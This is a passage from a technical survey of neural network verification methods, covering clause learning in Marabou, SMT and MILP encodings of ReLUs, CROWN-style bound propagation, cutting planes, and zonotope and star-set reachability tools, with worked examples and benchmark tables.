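In the example, the solver learned "f2 is active" for y ≥ 2.5. If the threshold rises to 2.7, the clause remains valid, because every output of at least 2.7 is also at least 2.5. If the threshold falls to 1.5, the clause is false, because f2 is inactive at the input (0.5, 1), where y = 1.5.

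Keeping invalid clauses can produce a false proof. The finished search at 2.5 yields the clauses "f2 is active", "f1 is active" and "f1 or f2 is inactive". They contradict each other, so a solver that kept them at 1.5 would immediately return UNSAT, even though (1, 0) is a counterexample.

Refinement is sufficient for a clause to remain valid, but other changes can also preserve it. When f2 is inactive, y is at most 2, so the clause "f2 is active" holds for every threshold above 2. To use it at 2.1, however, the solver would have to check the reason for the clause again.

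If the looser query was UNSAT, the stricter one is too and doesn't need a solver. Reuse therefore matters when the looser query ended in SAT or a timeout. In both cases, the solver has closed some branches that the next query would otherwise explore again. Even trivial clauses are useful here, because the next query starts a new search.

The implementation adds CaDiCaL to Marabou. At each point in the search, Marabou tightens its bounds and then passes the known phases to CaDiCaL, which checks them against the inherited clauses. CaDiCaL may find a contradiction, which closes the branch, or deduce the phases of more ReLUs. Each clause refers to every phase fixed on the failed branch, because Elsaleh and colleagues left shortening the clauses for future work.

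They tested reuse on three tasks:

| Task | Cases tested | Result without reuse | Result with reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the robustness radius for images of digits | 1,000 | 315.6 s on average, 160 solved | 233.5 s on average, 185 solved |
| Verifying a safety certificate for spacecraft docking by splitting the inputs | 491 | 84.1 s on average, 489 solved | 43.9 s on average, 491 solved |
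| Explaining the classification of traffic signs | 70 | 848.5 features on average | 844.2 features on average |

The search for the radius moves up and down, so each query may reuse only clauses from queries with a larger radius. Reusing these clauses made the search 1.35 times as fast, but more than 800 of the 1,000 cases remained unsolved.

Input splitting benefited more, with a 1.92x speedup. When a query times out, the solver cuts its input range in half, and both halves refine the original query. The 491 cases exclude another 189 that needed no splitting and so could not have benefited.

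Reusing clauses gave a small gain for explanations. The procedure tries to free a group of features together and, if that fails, tries a smaller group. The query for the smaller group is a refinement of the failed one, so the clauses carry over. The basic procedure, which frees one feature at a time, would not benefit because each query frees a feature that was fixed in the previous one. Even with groups, only 70 of 1,000 images produced any clauses to reuse.

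Reusing ruled-out combinations of phases also requires the network to stay the same, because retraining changes the weights and may make those combinations possible. Elsaleh and colleagues contrast their method with IVAN, a tool that verifies a modified network by reusing the case splits that worked well on the original. An outdated split may be inefficient, but it can't cause a false proof because the solver still checks both phases.

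### Whether learning pays for its overhead

On the robot queries, Isac and colleagues compared three sources of clauses. These are the average times in seconds:

| Source of the clauses | UNSAT queries | SAT queries |
|---|---|---|
| No clause learning | 8.29 | 0.054 |
| Trivial clauses | 3.18 | 0.094 |
| Minimal conflicts found by Gurobi | 3.09 | 0.091 |
| Marabou's proofs | 2.34 | 0.066 |

The version with only trivial clauses achieved 86% of the time savings on UNSAT queries. All three versions with learning also restarted and preferred to split on ReLUs that appeared often in recent clauses. These two techniques probably account for much of the gain. They also make trivial clauses more useful, because without the clauses, a search that restarts could return to closed branches. Clauses from proofs reduced the time by a further 26%. The version with Gurobi's clauses was slower, even though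 those clauses have no unnecessary parts, but it also used Gurobi for the linear programs, so the clauses may not be the reason.

On ACAS Xu, clauses from proofs cut the average time from 6,551 to 2,550 seconds, even without restarts or the new way of choosing ReLUs. Adding both reduced it to 2,204 seconds. Isac and colleagues did not test trivial clauses on this benchmark, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the proofs. They also tried shortening the clauses, because a shorter clause excludes more combinations, but the search for shorter clauses took more time than it saved and raised the average from 2,550 to 2,769 seconds.

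Learning helps least on queries that need few case splits. The SAT queries about the robot took a few hundredths of a second, and every kind of clause made them slightly slower. In the traffic sign experiment, the version without reuse was sometimes slightly ahead for about the first 20 seconds, while the version with reuse was still collecting clauses.

The bigger drawback of PICID's method may be that it can't use symbolic bound tightening. This technique can close a branch before the solver splits it, and the full Marabou's lead on the UNSAT activation-pattern queries suggests that it can help more than learned clauses. Isac and colleagues plan to make such bounds compatible with proofs, so that one solver can use both. NeuralSAT already combines strong bounds with learning because its clauses don't depend on proofs. Tools based on bound propagation can also use learned conflicts, which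 they express as linear inequalities called cutting planes.

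## General-purpose SMT solvers and mixed integer programming

A ReLU query doesn't strictly need a specialised verifier. Z3 and cvc5, two widely used SMT solvers, accept any mixture of linear arithmetic and logic. Gurobi solves mixed integer linear programs (MILPs), which are linear programs where some variables must be whole numbers. Any of the three can solve the small example. On larger networks, the SMT solvers soon fail, while Gurobi can do well if it starts from good bounds.

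### The example as an SMT problem

SMT-LIB has an if-then-else operator, `ite`, which can express a ReLU directly. The query y ≥ 2.5 becomes:

```
(set-logic QF_LRA)
(declare-const x1 Real)
(declare-const x2 Real)
(declare-const f1 Real)
(declare-const f2 Real)

(assert (and (<= (- 1.0) x1) (<= x1 1.0)))
(assert (and (<= (- 1.0) x2) (<= x2 1.0)))
(assert (= f1 (ite (>= (+ x1 x2) 0.0) (+ x1 x2) 0.0)))
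(assert (= f2 (ite (>= (- x1 x2) 0.0) (- x1 x2) 0.0)))
(assert (>= (+ f1 f2) 2.5))
(check-sat)
```

Unlike a VNN-LIB file, this file contains the network itself, so it grows with every weight.

The solver treats each `ite` as a disjunction of the ReLU's two phases. The arithmetic solver receives the matching equation only after the Boolean engine picks a phase. Until then, nothing connects f to b. For example, if the engine has made f2 inactive but has not yet chosen a phase for f1, the arithmetic solver can set f1 to 2.5 without finding a contradiction, even though b1 is never more than 2.

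A contradiction appears only when the phases of both ReLUs are fixed, so every clause the solver learns includes both ReLUs and excludes only one of the four phase combinations. The solver has to refute all four. With n ReLUs there can be 2^n combinations, and clause learning helps little if each clause includes every ReLU.

Adding the three inequalities of the triangle relaxation for each ReLU would fix this in the example. Assuming that either ReLU is inactive would then lead to a contradiction, so the solver would need to check only three cases. But the user would first have to compute bounds for every neuron, which is a large part of what a specialised verifier does.

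SMT solvers also usually calculate with exact fractions, whose numerators and denominators can become very long over many simplex steps. This is slow, but it avoids rounding errors. Marabou's developers relied on this exactness when they produced proof certificates for ACAS Xu. Wu and colleagues report in *Marabou 2.0* that the certificates had over 1.46 million leaves, and that Marabou's own checker certified more than 99.99% of them. A trusted SMT solver certified the rest, at most about 150 leaves.

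### The 2017 comparison

Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with four SMT solvers and Gurobi on two ACAS Xu networks. They ran eight queries, each checking whether a particular output could reach a given value, and gave each solver four hours per query.

| Solver | Queries solved | Time for each solved query |
|---|---|---|
| CVC4 | 0 | – |
| Z3 | 0 | – |
| Yices | 2 | 1 and 37 seconds |
| MathSat | 2 | 2,040 and 9,780 seconds |
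| Gurobi | 3 | 1 second |
| Reluplex | 8 | 2 to 93 seconds |

Katz and colleagues attributed the SMT solvers' poor results to exact arithmetic and the lack of direct support for ReLUs. Gurobi was faster than Reluplex on the three queries it solved. Its logs showed that those three needed no case splits and that it timed out on every query that needed them.

This was a small test by Reluplex's own developers, and every query was SAT, so it did not measure how well the solvers prove properties. The solvers have changed since then, and cvc5 has replaced CVC4. There seems to be no newer comparison of general SMT solvers on neural networks. Newer versions are probably faster, but the plain encoding still has an exponential number of cases.

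The Gurobi result is weaker evidence about integer programming in general, because Katz and colleagues' encoding used a very large constant in place of each neuron's bounds.

### Encoding a ReLU with a 0/1 variable

Suppose a ReLU's input b lies between l and u, with l < 0 < u. The MILP encoding adds a variable d that must be 0 or 1:

f ≥ 0, f ≥ b, f ≤ u·d and f ≤ b − l(1 − d).

If d = 0, the third inequality becomes f ≤ 0, so f is 0. Since f ≥ b, b is at most 0 and the ReLU is inactive. If d = 1, the fourth inequality becomes f ≤ b, so f equals b and the ReLU is active. In each case, the other upper bound on f has no effect because b lies between l and u.

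A MILP solver begins by letting d take any value from 0 to 1, which turns the problem into an ordinary linear program. In the example, l = −2 and u = 2, so the upper limits on f1 are

f1 ≤ 2·d1 and f1 ≤ b1 + 2 − 2·d1.

Adding them removes d1 and gives f1 ≤ b1/2 + 1, which is the upper edge of the triangle relaxation. The same holds for f2, so y is again at most 3. The relaxed program reaches this bound at the input (1, 0) with d1 = d2 = 0.75, as if each ReLU were three-quarters active. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) note in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* that relaxing d always produces Ehlers's triangle relaxation.

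The solver then branches by setting d1 to 0 or 1, and d2 as well if necessary, which produces the same three-leaf search tree as Marabou's case splits. The similarity extends to other verifiers. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* derives a family of algorithms from the MILP formulation and shows that this family includes earlier verification methods as special cases.

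A MILP solver can also optimise. If the user asks for the largest y instead of setting a threshold, a single run returns 2, which settles the query for every threshold. Tjeng and colleagues use this to find the smallest change to an image that alters its classification, instead of trying one size of change after another.

### Why tight bounds decide the running time

The encoding is correct for any l and u that contain the true range of b, but loose values can make it nearly useless. Suppose the user doesn't know the bounds in the example and uses −1,000 and 1,000. The relaxation then gives y ≤ x1 + 1,000, so y could be as high as 1,001. Even with f1 inactive, f2 could be as high as 501. The solver can't discard any branch until it has fixed both ReLUs. (Gurobi's own preprocessing would probably repair such a small example.)

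A very large constant also causes numerical trouble. MILP solvers use floating-point arithmetic and accept values of d that are almost integers. If a solver accepts d = 0.00001 as 0, the limit f ≤ 1,000,000·d allows a ReLU that is supposed to be inactive to output 10. With u = 2, the output can be at most 0.00002.

Researchers therefore started giving MILP solvers better bounds. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* tested Gurobi with bounds from Ehlers's relaxation rather than interval arithmetic. Tjeng and colleagues went further with their verifier, MIPVerify:

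- It first bounds each neuron by interval arithmetic and solves linear programs only if the neuron's phase is still undecided.
- It computes the bounds for the small range of allowed images instead of all possible images.
- It uses separate values for l and u. Some earlier encodings used the larger of the two magnitudes on both sides.

The third change matters when a ReLU's input range isn't centered on zero. If the input b lies between −1 and 9, the triangle's upper edge is at 0 when b = −1. An encoding that uses −9 and 9 as the bounds would allow an output as high as 4 at that point.

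Tjeng and colleagues removed these features one at a time on a network that classifies handwritten digits, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. These are the averages per image:

| Version | Computing the bounds | Solving the MILP | Search nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 3.4 s | 0.08 s | 1.9 |
| Without interval arithmetic first | 7.7 s | 0.11 s | 1.9 |
| With bounds for all possible images | 1.5 s | 56 s | 650 |
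| With the same magnitude for l and u | 4,465 s | 133 s | 1,279 |

The third row leaves out about an hour of computing bounds, which was needed only once because the same bounds apply to every image. In the last row, most of the extra time went into computing the bounds, probably because the linear programs for later layers rely on the looser encoding of earlier ones. With the full method, the solver needed no search for at least half of the images.

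Good bounds help because they settle the phases of most ReLUs in advance, and a ReLU with a known phase needs no variable d. They can also rule out rival labels whose highest possible score is below another label's lowest. Tjeng and colleagues measured both effects on five digit classifiers:

| Network | ReLUs | ReLUs still undecided | Rival labels ruled out, of 9 | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
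| Small convolutional, certified training | 4,804 | 121 | 6.6 | 3.5 s |
| Small convolutional, adversarial training | 4,804 | 546 | 3.1 | 136 s |
| Large convolutional, certified training | 48,064 | 312 | 6.9 | 46 s |
| Two hidden layers, adversarial training | 400 | 55 | 4.8 | 3.7 s |
| One hidden layer, certified training | 500 | 298 | 0 | 312 s |

Certified training makes a network robust by minimising a proven upper bound on its worst-case error, and adversarial training does so by training it on inputs produced by attacks. The first two networks have the same architecture, but one took almost 40 times as long to verify as the other. The network with 500 ReLUs took longer than the one with 48,064.

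On the first network, MIPVerify determined for every test image whether a change of the allowed size could cause an error, and found that it could for 4.38% of them. A strong attack had found errors on 4.11%, and the best earlier proof had given an upper bound of 5.82%. But on the network with 500 ReLUs, MIPVerify reached its 20-minute limit on 372 images that another verifier had proved robust. That verifier uses a different convex relaxation, which the network had been trained to suit.

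Tjeng and colleagues also report that MIPVerify was 100 to 1,000 times as fast as Reluplex at finding the smallest harmful change to an image. They took Reluplex's times from another paper, so differences in hardware may explain part of the gap, but hardly all. The large gap suggests that the encoding was a major reason for Gurobi's poor results in 2017. This evidence isn't conclusive, because many ACAS Xu queries cover much larger input ranges than small image changes do, and so leave more ReLUs undecided.

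### Marabou's MILP mode

With the option `--milp`, Marabou preprocesses the query and tightens the bounds as usual, then encodes the whole problem as a MILP and uses Gurobi to solve it. This option requires Marabou to be compiled with Gurobi. The encoding needs tight bounds, and the user doesn't have to compute them separately.

The encoding is exact only for piecewise-linear functions. Marabou replaces other functions, such as the sigmoid, with a convex relaxation, so a solution may not hold for the original network.

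Wu and colleagues added this mode because Gurobi and Marabou's own search can do well on different queries. Some of the evidence comes from the DeepSoI experiments, where Wu and colleagues also ran Gurobi on MIPVerify's encoding. With the same starting bounds and time limit, the MILP approach settled 673 queries, compared with DeepSoI's 730, although the MILP results for the individual sets add up to 672. There were 11 sets of 90 queries, and these are the six with a difference of more than two:

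| Networks | ReLUs | Settled by MILP | Settled by DeepSoI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, two hidden layers | 512 | 77 | 70 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, base | 1,226 | 76 | 73 |
| Digits, six hidden layers | 1,536 | 23 | 35 |
| Taxiing aircraft, second network | 2,048 | 40 | 71 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, wide | 4,804 | 38 | 42 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, deep | 5,196 | 30 | 51 |

MILP did better on the two smallest networks in this table, and DeepSoI did better on the other four, but size doesn't reliably predict which solver will do better. On another taxiing network with 2,752 ReLUs, MILP solved 89 queries and DeepSoI solved 88.

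MILP and DeepSoI both solved all 90 queries about each of two traffic sign networks. On the smaller network, MILP averaged 28 seconds and DeepSoI 169. On the larger one, MILP averaged 262 seconds and DeepSoI 116.

Running both methods on every query, each on its own processor, would have settled at least 742 queries. That is only 12 more than DeepSoI alone, so most of the benefit would have come from answering some queries sooner. The `--milp` option is therefore worth trying on a small network or after a timeout, but there is little reason to expect it to succeed on a large network.

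Other verifiers make similar use of MILP solvers. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), the developers of α,β-CROWN say that it uses a MILP formulation for smaller networks, with tight bounds from its own bound propagation.

### Where general solvers still fit

Z3 and cvc5 are practical for networks with perhaps a few dozen ReLUs. According to Katz and colleagues, earlier tools had handled only networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. At this size, a general solver is useful for checking an encoding or another verifier's answer, because the user can write out the whole problem and the arithmetic is exact.

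They can also answer questions that don't fit the form of a verification query, because they accept "for every" inside the question, for example:

Is there an x1 such that y ≥ 1.5 for every allowed x2?

In the small example, the answer is yes whenever x1 is at least 0.75. Z3 and cvc5 can handle such questions in linear arithmetic, but each "for every" in a question makes the problem much harder, so this works only for very small networks.

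Larger systems with rich specifications are usually better verified with two tools. A specialised verifier proves a simple property of the network, and a general theorem prover uses that property in a proof about the whole system. Vehicle connects the two. According to Wu and colleagues, Vehicle uses Marabou as its default verifier because Marabou accepts a wider range of constraints than more specialised tools.

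Nonlinear functions such as sine, exponential and tanh need a different kind of solver, such as dReal. It is delta-complete, which means that it returns either UNSAT or "delta-SAT". UNSAT means that the query has no solution, while delta-SAT means only that a solution exists if every condition may be off by up to δ, a small tolerance that the user chooses. The query y > 2 on the example network has no solution, but dReal could return delta-SAT because y can be exactly 2. The user should therefore run the network on the suggested input before treating it as a counterexample.

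dReal works by repeatedly dividing the ranges of variables, so it is best suited to problems with few of them. A typical use is to check a Lyapunov function, a function whose steady decrease proves that a controlled system settles into its target state. Specialised verifiers now compete here too. α,β-CROWN supports trigonometric functions and can branch on general nonlinear ones, and its developers told Kaulen and colleagues that a new technique had cut the running time for Lyapunov functions by more than half.

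Verifying the code that will actually run may require a bit-precise check, which accounts for every rounding step. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100 million leaves 100 million unchanged, so the order in which numbers are added can affect a network's output. SMT solvers can represent this rounding exactly, usually by translating each operation into a formula about individual bits. A single multiplication can require thousands of logical operations, which limits this approach to small networks, but it can also cover the surrounding code, such as input normalisation.

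*Verifying Floating-Point Programs in Stainless* (2026) compared three SMT solvers on such checks, though for ordinary programs rather than neural networks. Where Bitwuzla ran without errors, it did better than cvc5, most clearly on numerical library functions, and cvc5 did better than Z3. But Bitwuzla doesn't support unbounded integers or algebraic data types and returned errors on more than 1,200 checks, so cvc5 solved more overall. If these results carry over to network code, Bitwuzla would be the first solver to try for purely numerical code and cvc5 for code that also uses richer data types.

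## Bound propagation and reachable-set tools

SMT and integer programming solvers look for values that satisfy all the constraints at once. Most of the current leading verifiers instead start by computing bounds on the output that hold for the whole input range, and divide the problem only if these bounds are too loose. Interval arithmetic is the simplest method of this kind, but its bound of y ≤ 4 on the small example was loose because it ignores how the neurons depend on each other. α,β-CROWN tracks these dependencies with linear inequalities, and CORA, PyRAT, nnenum and NNV track them with geometric sets.

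### A linear bound by backward substitution

CROWN, a method from 2018, starts at the output and works back to the inputs, replacing each layer with linear bounds in terms of the layer before it. In the example, the upper edge of each ReLU's triangle relaxation is f ≤ b/2 + 1. Substituting backwards from y = f1 + f2 makes x2 cancel and gives the bound already familiar from Marabou:

y ≤ b1/2 + b2/2 + 2 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3.

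The substitution uses upper bounds on f1 and f2 because both have positive weights. A ReLU with a negative weight would need a lower bound instead. Finding the maximum over the input box is just as easy with thousands of inputs. If every input may move by up to ε from a centre point c, the largest value of a linear expression a·x + k is

a·c + ε(|a1| + |a2| + …) + k.

CROWN also needs the range of every ReLU's input, which it finds by treating each hidden neuron in turn as if it were the output.

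### Alpha: adjustable lower slopes

The triangle has two lower edges, f ≥ 0 and f ≥ b, but backward substitution can use only one line. CROWN uses f ≥ α·b, which is valid for any α between 0 and 1. With the same α for both ReLUs, the lower bound in the example is

y ≥ α·b1 + α·b2 = 2α·x1.

On the original input box, x1 can be −1, so the bound is −2α. The best choice is α = 0, which gives the true minimum of 0. Now suppose x1 is at least 0.1 and we want to prove that y stays above 0.05. The bound is then 0.2α. Setting α = 1 gives 0.2, which proves the property, but α = 0 gives 0, which doesn't.

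The best slope therefore depends on the query. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent, much as training adjusts a network's weights. The bound remains valid if the ascent stops early, though it may be looser. If the ranges of the hidden neurons stay fixed, the best slopes give the same bound as the linear program built from the triangles. Adjusting the slopes can also narrow those ranges, which can make the bound tighter than the linear program's.

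### Beta: multipliers for split constraints

If the bound is still too loose, the tool uses branch and bound. It splits on a ReLU, computes a new bound for each phase, discards the branches whose bounds rule out a violation, and splits the others again.

When CROWN makes a ReLU inactive, it replaces f with 0 but does not enforce the condition b ≤ 0, so the search can get stuck. In the example with x1 ≥ 0.1, the branch where both ReLUs are inactive has y = 0, which is below 0.05, and no ReLU left to split. But this branch contains no inputs, because b1 + b2 = 2·x1 is at least 0.2. Xu and colleagues point out that branch and bound with CROWN's bounds alone is therefore incomplete. Their verifier calls an LP solver to detect empty branches, but only when necessary.

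Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, put the split conditions into the bound itself. They multiply each condition by a number β ≥ 0 and add it to the linear expression. Since b1 and b2 can't be positive in this branch,

y ≥ β·b1 + β·b2 = 2β·x1 ≥ 0.2β.

With β = 1, the bound is 0.2, which closes the branch. The bound grows without limit as β increases, which can only happen if the branch is empty. Any β ≥ 0 gives a valid bound, so the tool can adjust these multipliers by gradient ascent too.

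### Why this suits a GPU

Bound propagation consists mostly of matrix multiplications, much like running the network, so a GPU can do it for many branches at once. An LP solver handles the split conditions exactly, but its steps mostly depend on each other, so it is hard to run efficiently on a GPU. β-CROWN solves an equivalent problem approximately with a few gradient steps. The approximation may lead to more branches, but the GPU can process them much faster.

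Xu and colleagues report about a 30-fold speedup over a basic branch-and-bound verifier that uses linear programs (LPs), and up to a 3-fold speedup over the best complete verifiers of the time. Wang and colleagues report speedups of up to three orders of magnitude over LP-based branch and bound on a common set of image queries. Both comparisons come from the methods' developers, and part of the gain comes from using GPUs.

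### BICCOS: cutting planes from closed branches

PICID and NeuralSAT learn clauses from failed branches. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2024) introduces BICCOS, which brings a similar idea to α,β-CROWN. BICCOS expresses each clause as a cutting plane, a linear inequality that tightens the relaxation without excluding any possible behavior of the network.

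The inequalities use the 0/1 variables of the MILP encoding, where d = 1 means that a ReLU is active. If the branch with f1 active and f2 inactive fails, the cut is

d1 − d2 ≤ 0,

which excludes d1 = 1 with d2 = 0. Like a trivial clause, this cut doesn't help in the rest of the same search tree, so BICCOS tries to shorten it. It removes the splits that improved the bound least and checks whether the branch still fails. In the query y ≥ 2.5, it can remove f1, which leaves d2 ≥ 1. This shorter cut also applies to branches where f1 is inactive.

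BICCOS also builds several small search trees before the main search, each with different splits, because a cut from one tree can close branches in another. In the main search, it explores branches with few splits first, since these produce shorter cuts.

An earlier extension, GCP-CROWN, could already use cutting planes but took them from a MILP solver, which may find none in time on a large network. The numbers of proved properties reflect this:

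| Benchmark | β-CROWN | GCP-CROWN with MILP cuts | BICCOS | Most that could hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OVAL, small image networks | 20 | 25 | 26 | 29 |
| CIFAR-100 | 119 | 119 | 125 | 168 |
| TinyImageNet | 135 | 134 | 140 | 157 |

The last column is an upper limit, and some of these properties may be false. On OVAL, the MILP cuts accounted for most of the gain. They made almost no difference on the larger networks, where BICCOS proved only a few more properties than β-CROWN.

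### GenBaB: branching on smooth functions

Smooth functions such as the sigmoid and sine have no obvious place to split, unlike a ReLU, which splits at zero. Splitting them still helps because straight lines fit each part of the curve more closely than the whole. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) extends branch and bound to such functions with a method called GenBaB, which also handles functions of several inputs, such as the products in transformers.

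GenBaB chooses a splitting point by minimising the total area between the upper and lower lines on the two sides. It computes the best points for many ranges in advance and stores them in a table. This took between 49 seconds and 13 minutes per model. GenBaB chooses a neuron by estimating how much each possible split would improve the final bound. It saves time by reusing linear bounds from the first pass, which connect each neuron directly to the inputs.

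Shi and colleagues tested each part on networks with the size label 4×100, meaning four layers with 100 neurons in each hidden layer. They used 100 robustness queries per network that plain CROWN couldn't prove and an attack couldn't refute. These are the numbers proved:

| Activation function | No branching | Older rule for choosing neurons, split at the midpoint | New rule for choosing neurons | New rule and optimised splitting points |
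|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 28 | 34 | 57 | 58 |
| Tanh | 25 | 34 | 48 | 49 |
| Sine | 4 | 9 | 56 | 60 |
| GeLU | 44 | 64 | 74 | 82 |

Choosing the right neuron mattered more than choosing the splitting point, except for GeLU, where the two were about equally important.

Branching on smooth functions added much less in networks that also contain ReLUs. On one small vision transformer, α,β-CROWN proved 1 property without branching, 47 when it branched only on ReLUs, and 49 when it branched on every function. The electrical grid benchmark, ml4acopf, had 23 queries, one of which was SAT. α,β-CROWN proved 16 of the other 22 without branching. With the new rule, it proved 21 when it branched only on ReLUs and all 22 when it branched on every function.

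Like Marabou's refinement of sigmoids, GenBaB is not complete for networks with smooth functions. Shi and colleagues also found a problem in results published in 2022, which reported that Marabou had proved one sigmoid network robust on 96 of 100 images. An attack had already found counterexamples for 8 of the 100. If both counts refer to the same queries, at least 4 of the claimed proofs are wrong.

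### Clip-and-Verify: removing inputs that can't matter

A bound that is too loose to prove a property may still prove it for some of the inputs. In the example, y ≤ x1 + 2 doesn't exclude y ≥ 2.5, but it does show that a violation needs x1 ≥ 0.5. The verifier can therefore discard the rest of the box and compute the bounds again. Now b1 and b2 lie between −0.5 and 2, and the upper edge of each triangle becomes f ≤ 0.8·b + 0.4. Substituting backwards gives

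y ≤ 1.6·x1 + 0.8 ≤ 2.4.

The query is UNSAT, and the verifier didn't have to split on any ReLU.

*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) extends α,β-CROWN with this idea. Its relaxed version shrinks the input box as above, using a simple formula for each input. Its complete version keeps the exact linear constraint and uses it to tighten the bounds of individual neurons. With one constraint, this is equivalent to filling a bag with divisible goods of different values and weights, where sorting the goods by their ratio of value to weight and taking the best first gives the optimum. The method handles several constraints one after another. One round took 0.0028 seconds on a GPU, while Gurobi, limited to ten iterations, took 2.47 seconds. Both came close to the exact bounds.

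Zhou and colleagues compared the versions on benchmarks where α,β-CROWN splits the input range. The table shows the number of subproblems and the total time:

| Benchmark | No clipping | Relaxed clipping after each split | Complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of neural controllers | 142.3 million, 115 s | 66.4 million, 98 s | 5.3 million, 84 s |
| ACAS Xu | 7.2 million, 281 s | 2.6 million, 150 s | 1.5 million, 169 s |
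| Networks used in databases and other computer systems | 4.4 million, 1,581 s | 2.3 million, 1,166 s | 2.1 million, 2,846 s |

Complete clipping always produced the fewest subproblems, but on the last benchmark it took longer than no clipping because each subproblem needed more work. Across the three benchmarks, clipping's main benefit was speed, as it led to only one additional proof, on ACAS Xu.

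Clipping made a bigger difference on harder problems. Zhou and colleagues tried to prove that a neural controller stabilises a quadrotor. Without clipping, α,β-CROWN had no result after three days. It finished in 58 hours with relaxed clipping and in 22 hours with complete clipping. For a larger region of starting states, only complete clipping finished within the limit, taking 29 hours.

### Zonotopes: CORA and PyRAT

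Reachable-set tools pass a set of inputs through the network and check whether the resulting set of outputs contains a violation. CORA and PyRAT represent these sets as zonotopes. A zonotope is the set of all points formed by adding several fixed vectors to a centre, each multiplied by its own number between −1 and 1. The example's input box is the zonotope with x1 = e1 and x2 = e2, where e1 and e2 each range from −1 to 1.

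Weighted sums don't cause any loss of precision, because the result is again a zonotope:

b1 = e1 + e2 and b2 = e1 − e2.

A ReLU with a known phase doesn't either. If the phase is undecided, the true result is usually not a zonotope, so the tool encloses the ReLU between two parallel lines and adds a new number for the uncertainty. For a range of [−2, 2], a common choice is the lines b/2 and b/2 + 1:

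f1 = b1/2 + 0.5 + 0.5·e3 and f2 = b2/2 + 0.5 + 0.5·e4.

Adding them gives

y = e1 + 1 + 0.5·e3 + 0.5·e4,

so y lies between −1 and 3. The upper bound is the same as CROWN's, because e2 cancels just as x2 did. The lower bound of −1 is worse than the true minimum of 0, because the parallel lines leave more room below the ReLU than the triangle does.

Both tools split the problem to reduce such errors. Ladner and colleagues describe how CORA splits inputs and neurons at the same time and repeatedly encloses the set of inputs that could still be unsafe. In the example, the formula for y allows y ≥ 2.5 only if e1, and therefore x1, is at least 0.5, which is the same restriction that clipping finds.

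PyRAT splits the inputs of small networks and the ReLUs of larger ones. Its developers told Kaulen and colleagues that it is complete for ReLU networks. PyRAT can also relate the zonotopes of several inputs or networks to each other, a feature it used for the linked-network queries of VNN-LIB 2.0.

### Star sets: nnenum and NNV

A star set also has a centre and directions, but it allows any linear inequalities on the multipliers, not just the limits −1 and 1. It can therefore represent any bounded convex set with flat sides, whereas a zonotope must be symmetric about its centre. If x1 + x2 ≤ 0 cuts the example's input square in half, a star set can represent the resulting triangle exactly by adding one inequality, while a zonotope has to enclose the triangle in a larger set.

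This lets the tool handle ReLUs exactly. When a ReLU's phase is undecided, the tool splits the star set into active and inactive parts and continues with both. In the example, this produces four star sets, one for each row in the original table of phase combinations, and together they give the exact output range of 0 to 2. The number of sets can double with each undecided ReLU, so the method quickly becomes too slow for large networks.

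The alternative is to keep one star set and add the triangle inequalities for each undecided ReLU. In the example, this gives a range of 0 to 3. Computing the bounds of a star set generally requires solving linear programs, while the bounds of a zonotope only require adding up numbers.

NNV combines these methods. Ladner and colleagues report that it first looks for a counterexample by running the network on samples. It then tries a loose approximation, a tighter one, and finally exact analysis if possible. When a property is violated, the exact analysis can produce the complete set of counterexample inputs, whereas most verifiers return a single point. For the query y ≥ 1.5, this set contains every allowed input with x1 ≥ 0.75 or x1 + |x2| ≥ 1.5. NNV also has a statistical sampling mode for larger networks, which gives only probabilistic guarantees.

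Star sets seem to work best on networks with few inputs. In the competition results that Zhou and colleagues collected for *Clip-and-Verify*, nnenum proved 139 properties on ACAS Xu, whose networks have five inputs, and α,β-CROWN without clipping proved 138. On the OVAL image networks, nnenum proved only 3 properties, while β-CROWN proved 20. The nnenum figures date from 2021 and come from different hardware, so small differences mean little.

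Reachable sets are also useful when the network is part of a larger system. CORA and NNV can take the set of possible control commands, compute where they could move a vehicle, and use the resulting positions as the network's next inputs.

### How far the families have merged

The tools now share many of their methods. Marabou uses CROWN-style bounds between its case splits, and NeuralSAT combines clause learning with bound propagation. α,β-CROWN uses a MILP solver for some smaller networks and turns failed branches into cuts. nnenum has added zonotopes and bounds similar to CROWN's. According to *Clip-and-Verify*, shrinking the input region with an output condition generalises an earlier technique for zonotopes.

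Vibecheck, a newcomer to the 2026 competition, combines bound propagation, adjustable slopes, zonotopes, star sets, MILP solving and GPU-based branch and bound. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

Another important difference is how the tools handle extra linear constraints. Marabou adds a condition that links an input, a hidden neuron and an output to its linear program as another inequality. Bound propagation has to include the condition through a multiplier, as with β, or use it to shrink the input region. The last column of the table describes what each method can represent, though users may still lack a convenient way to enter such a constraint.

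| Tool | Core method | Supported layers | Complete? | Extra linear constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z3, cvc5 | Boolean search with exact arithmetic | Anything written in linear arithmetic | Yes, for linear arithmetic | Any variables, directly |
| Marabou | Case splits and DeepSoI, with CROWN-style bounds | Piecewise-linear functions; sigmoid, tanh, softmax and products with relaxations | For piecewise-linear networks | Any mix of inputs, hidden neurons and outputs, directly |
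| NeuralSAT | Clause learning with linear bounds | Entered all 24 regular benchmarks in 2026, including transformers | For ReLU networks | Input and output conditions in VNN-LIB; no score on the linked-network benchmarks |
| α,β-CROWN | Linear bounds with branch and bound | Convolutional, recurrent and transformer layers; many smooth functions | For ReLU networks | Inputs through clipping; hidden neurons through GCP-CROWN; linked networks through VNN-LIB 2.0 |
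| CORA | Zonotopes with splitting | Fully connected and convolutional layers; ReLU and sigmoid | No claim in its competition description | Usually approximate, because a cut zonotope has to be enclosed again |
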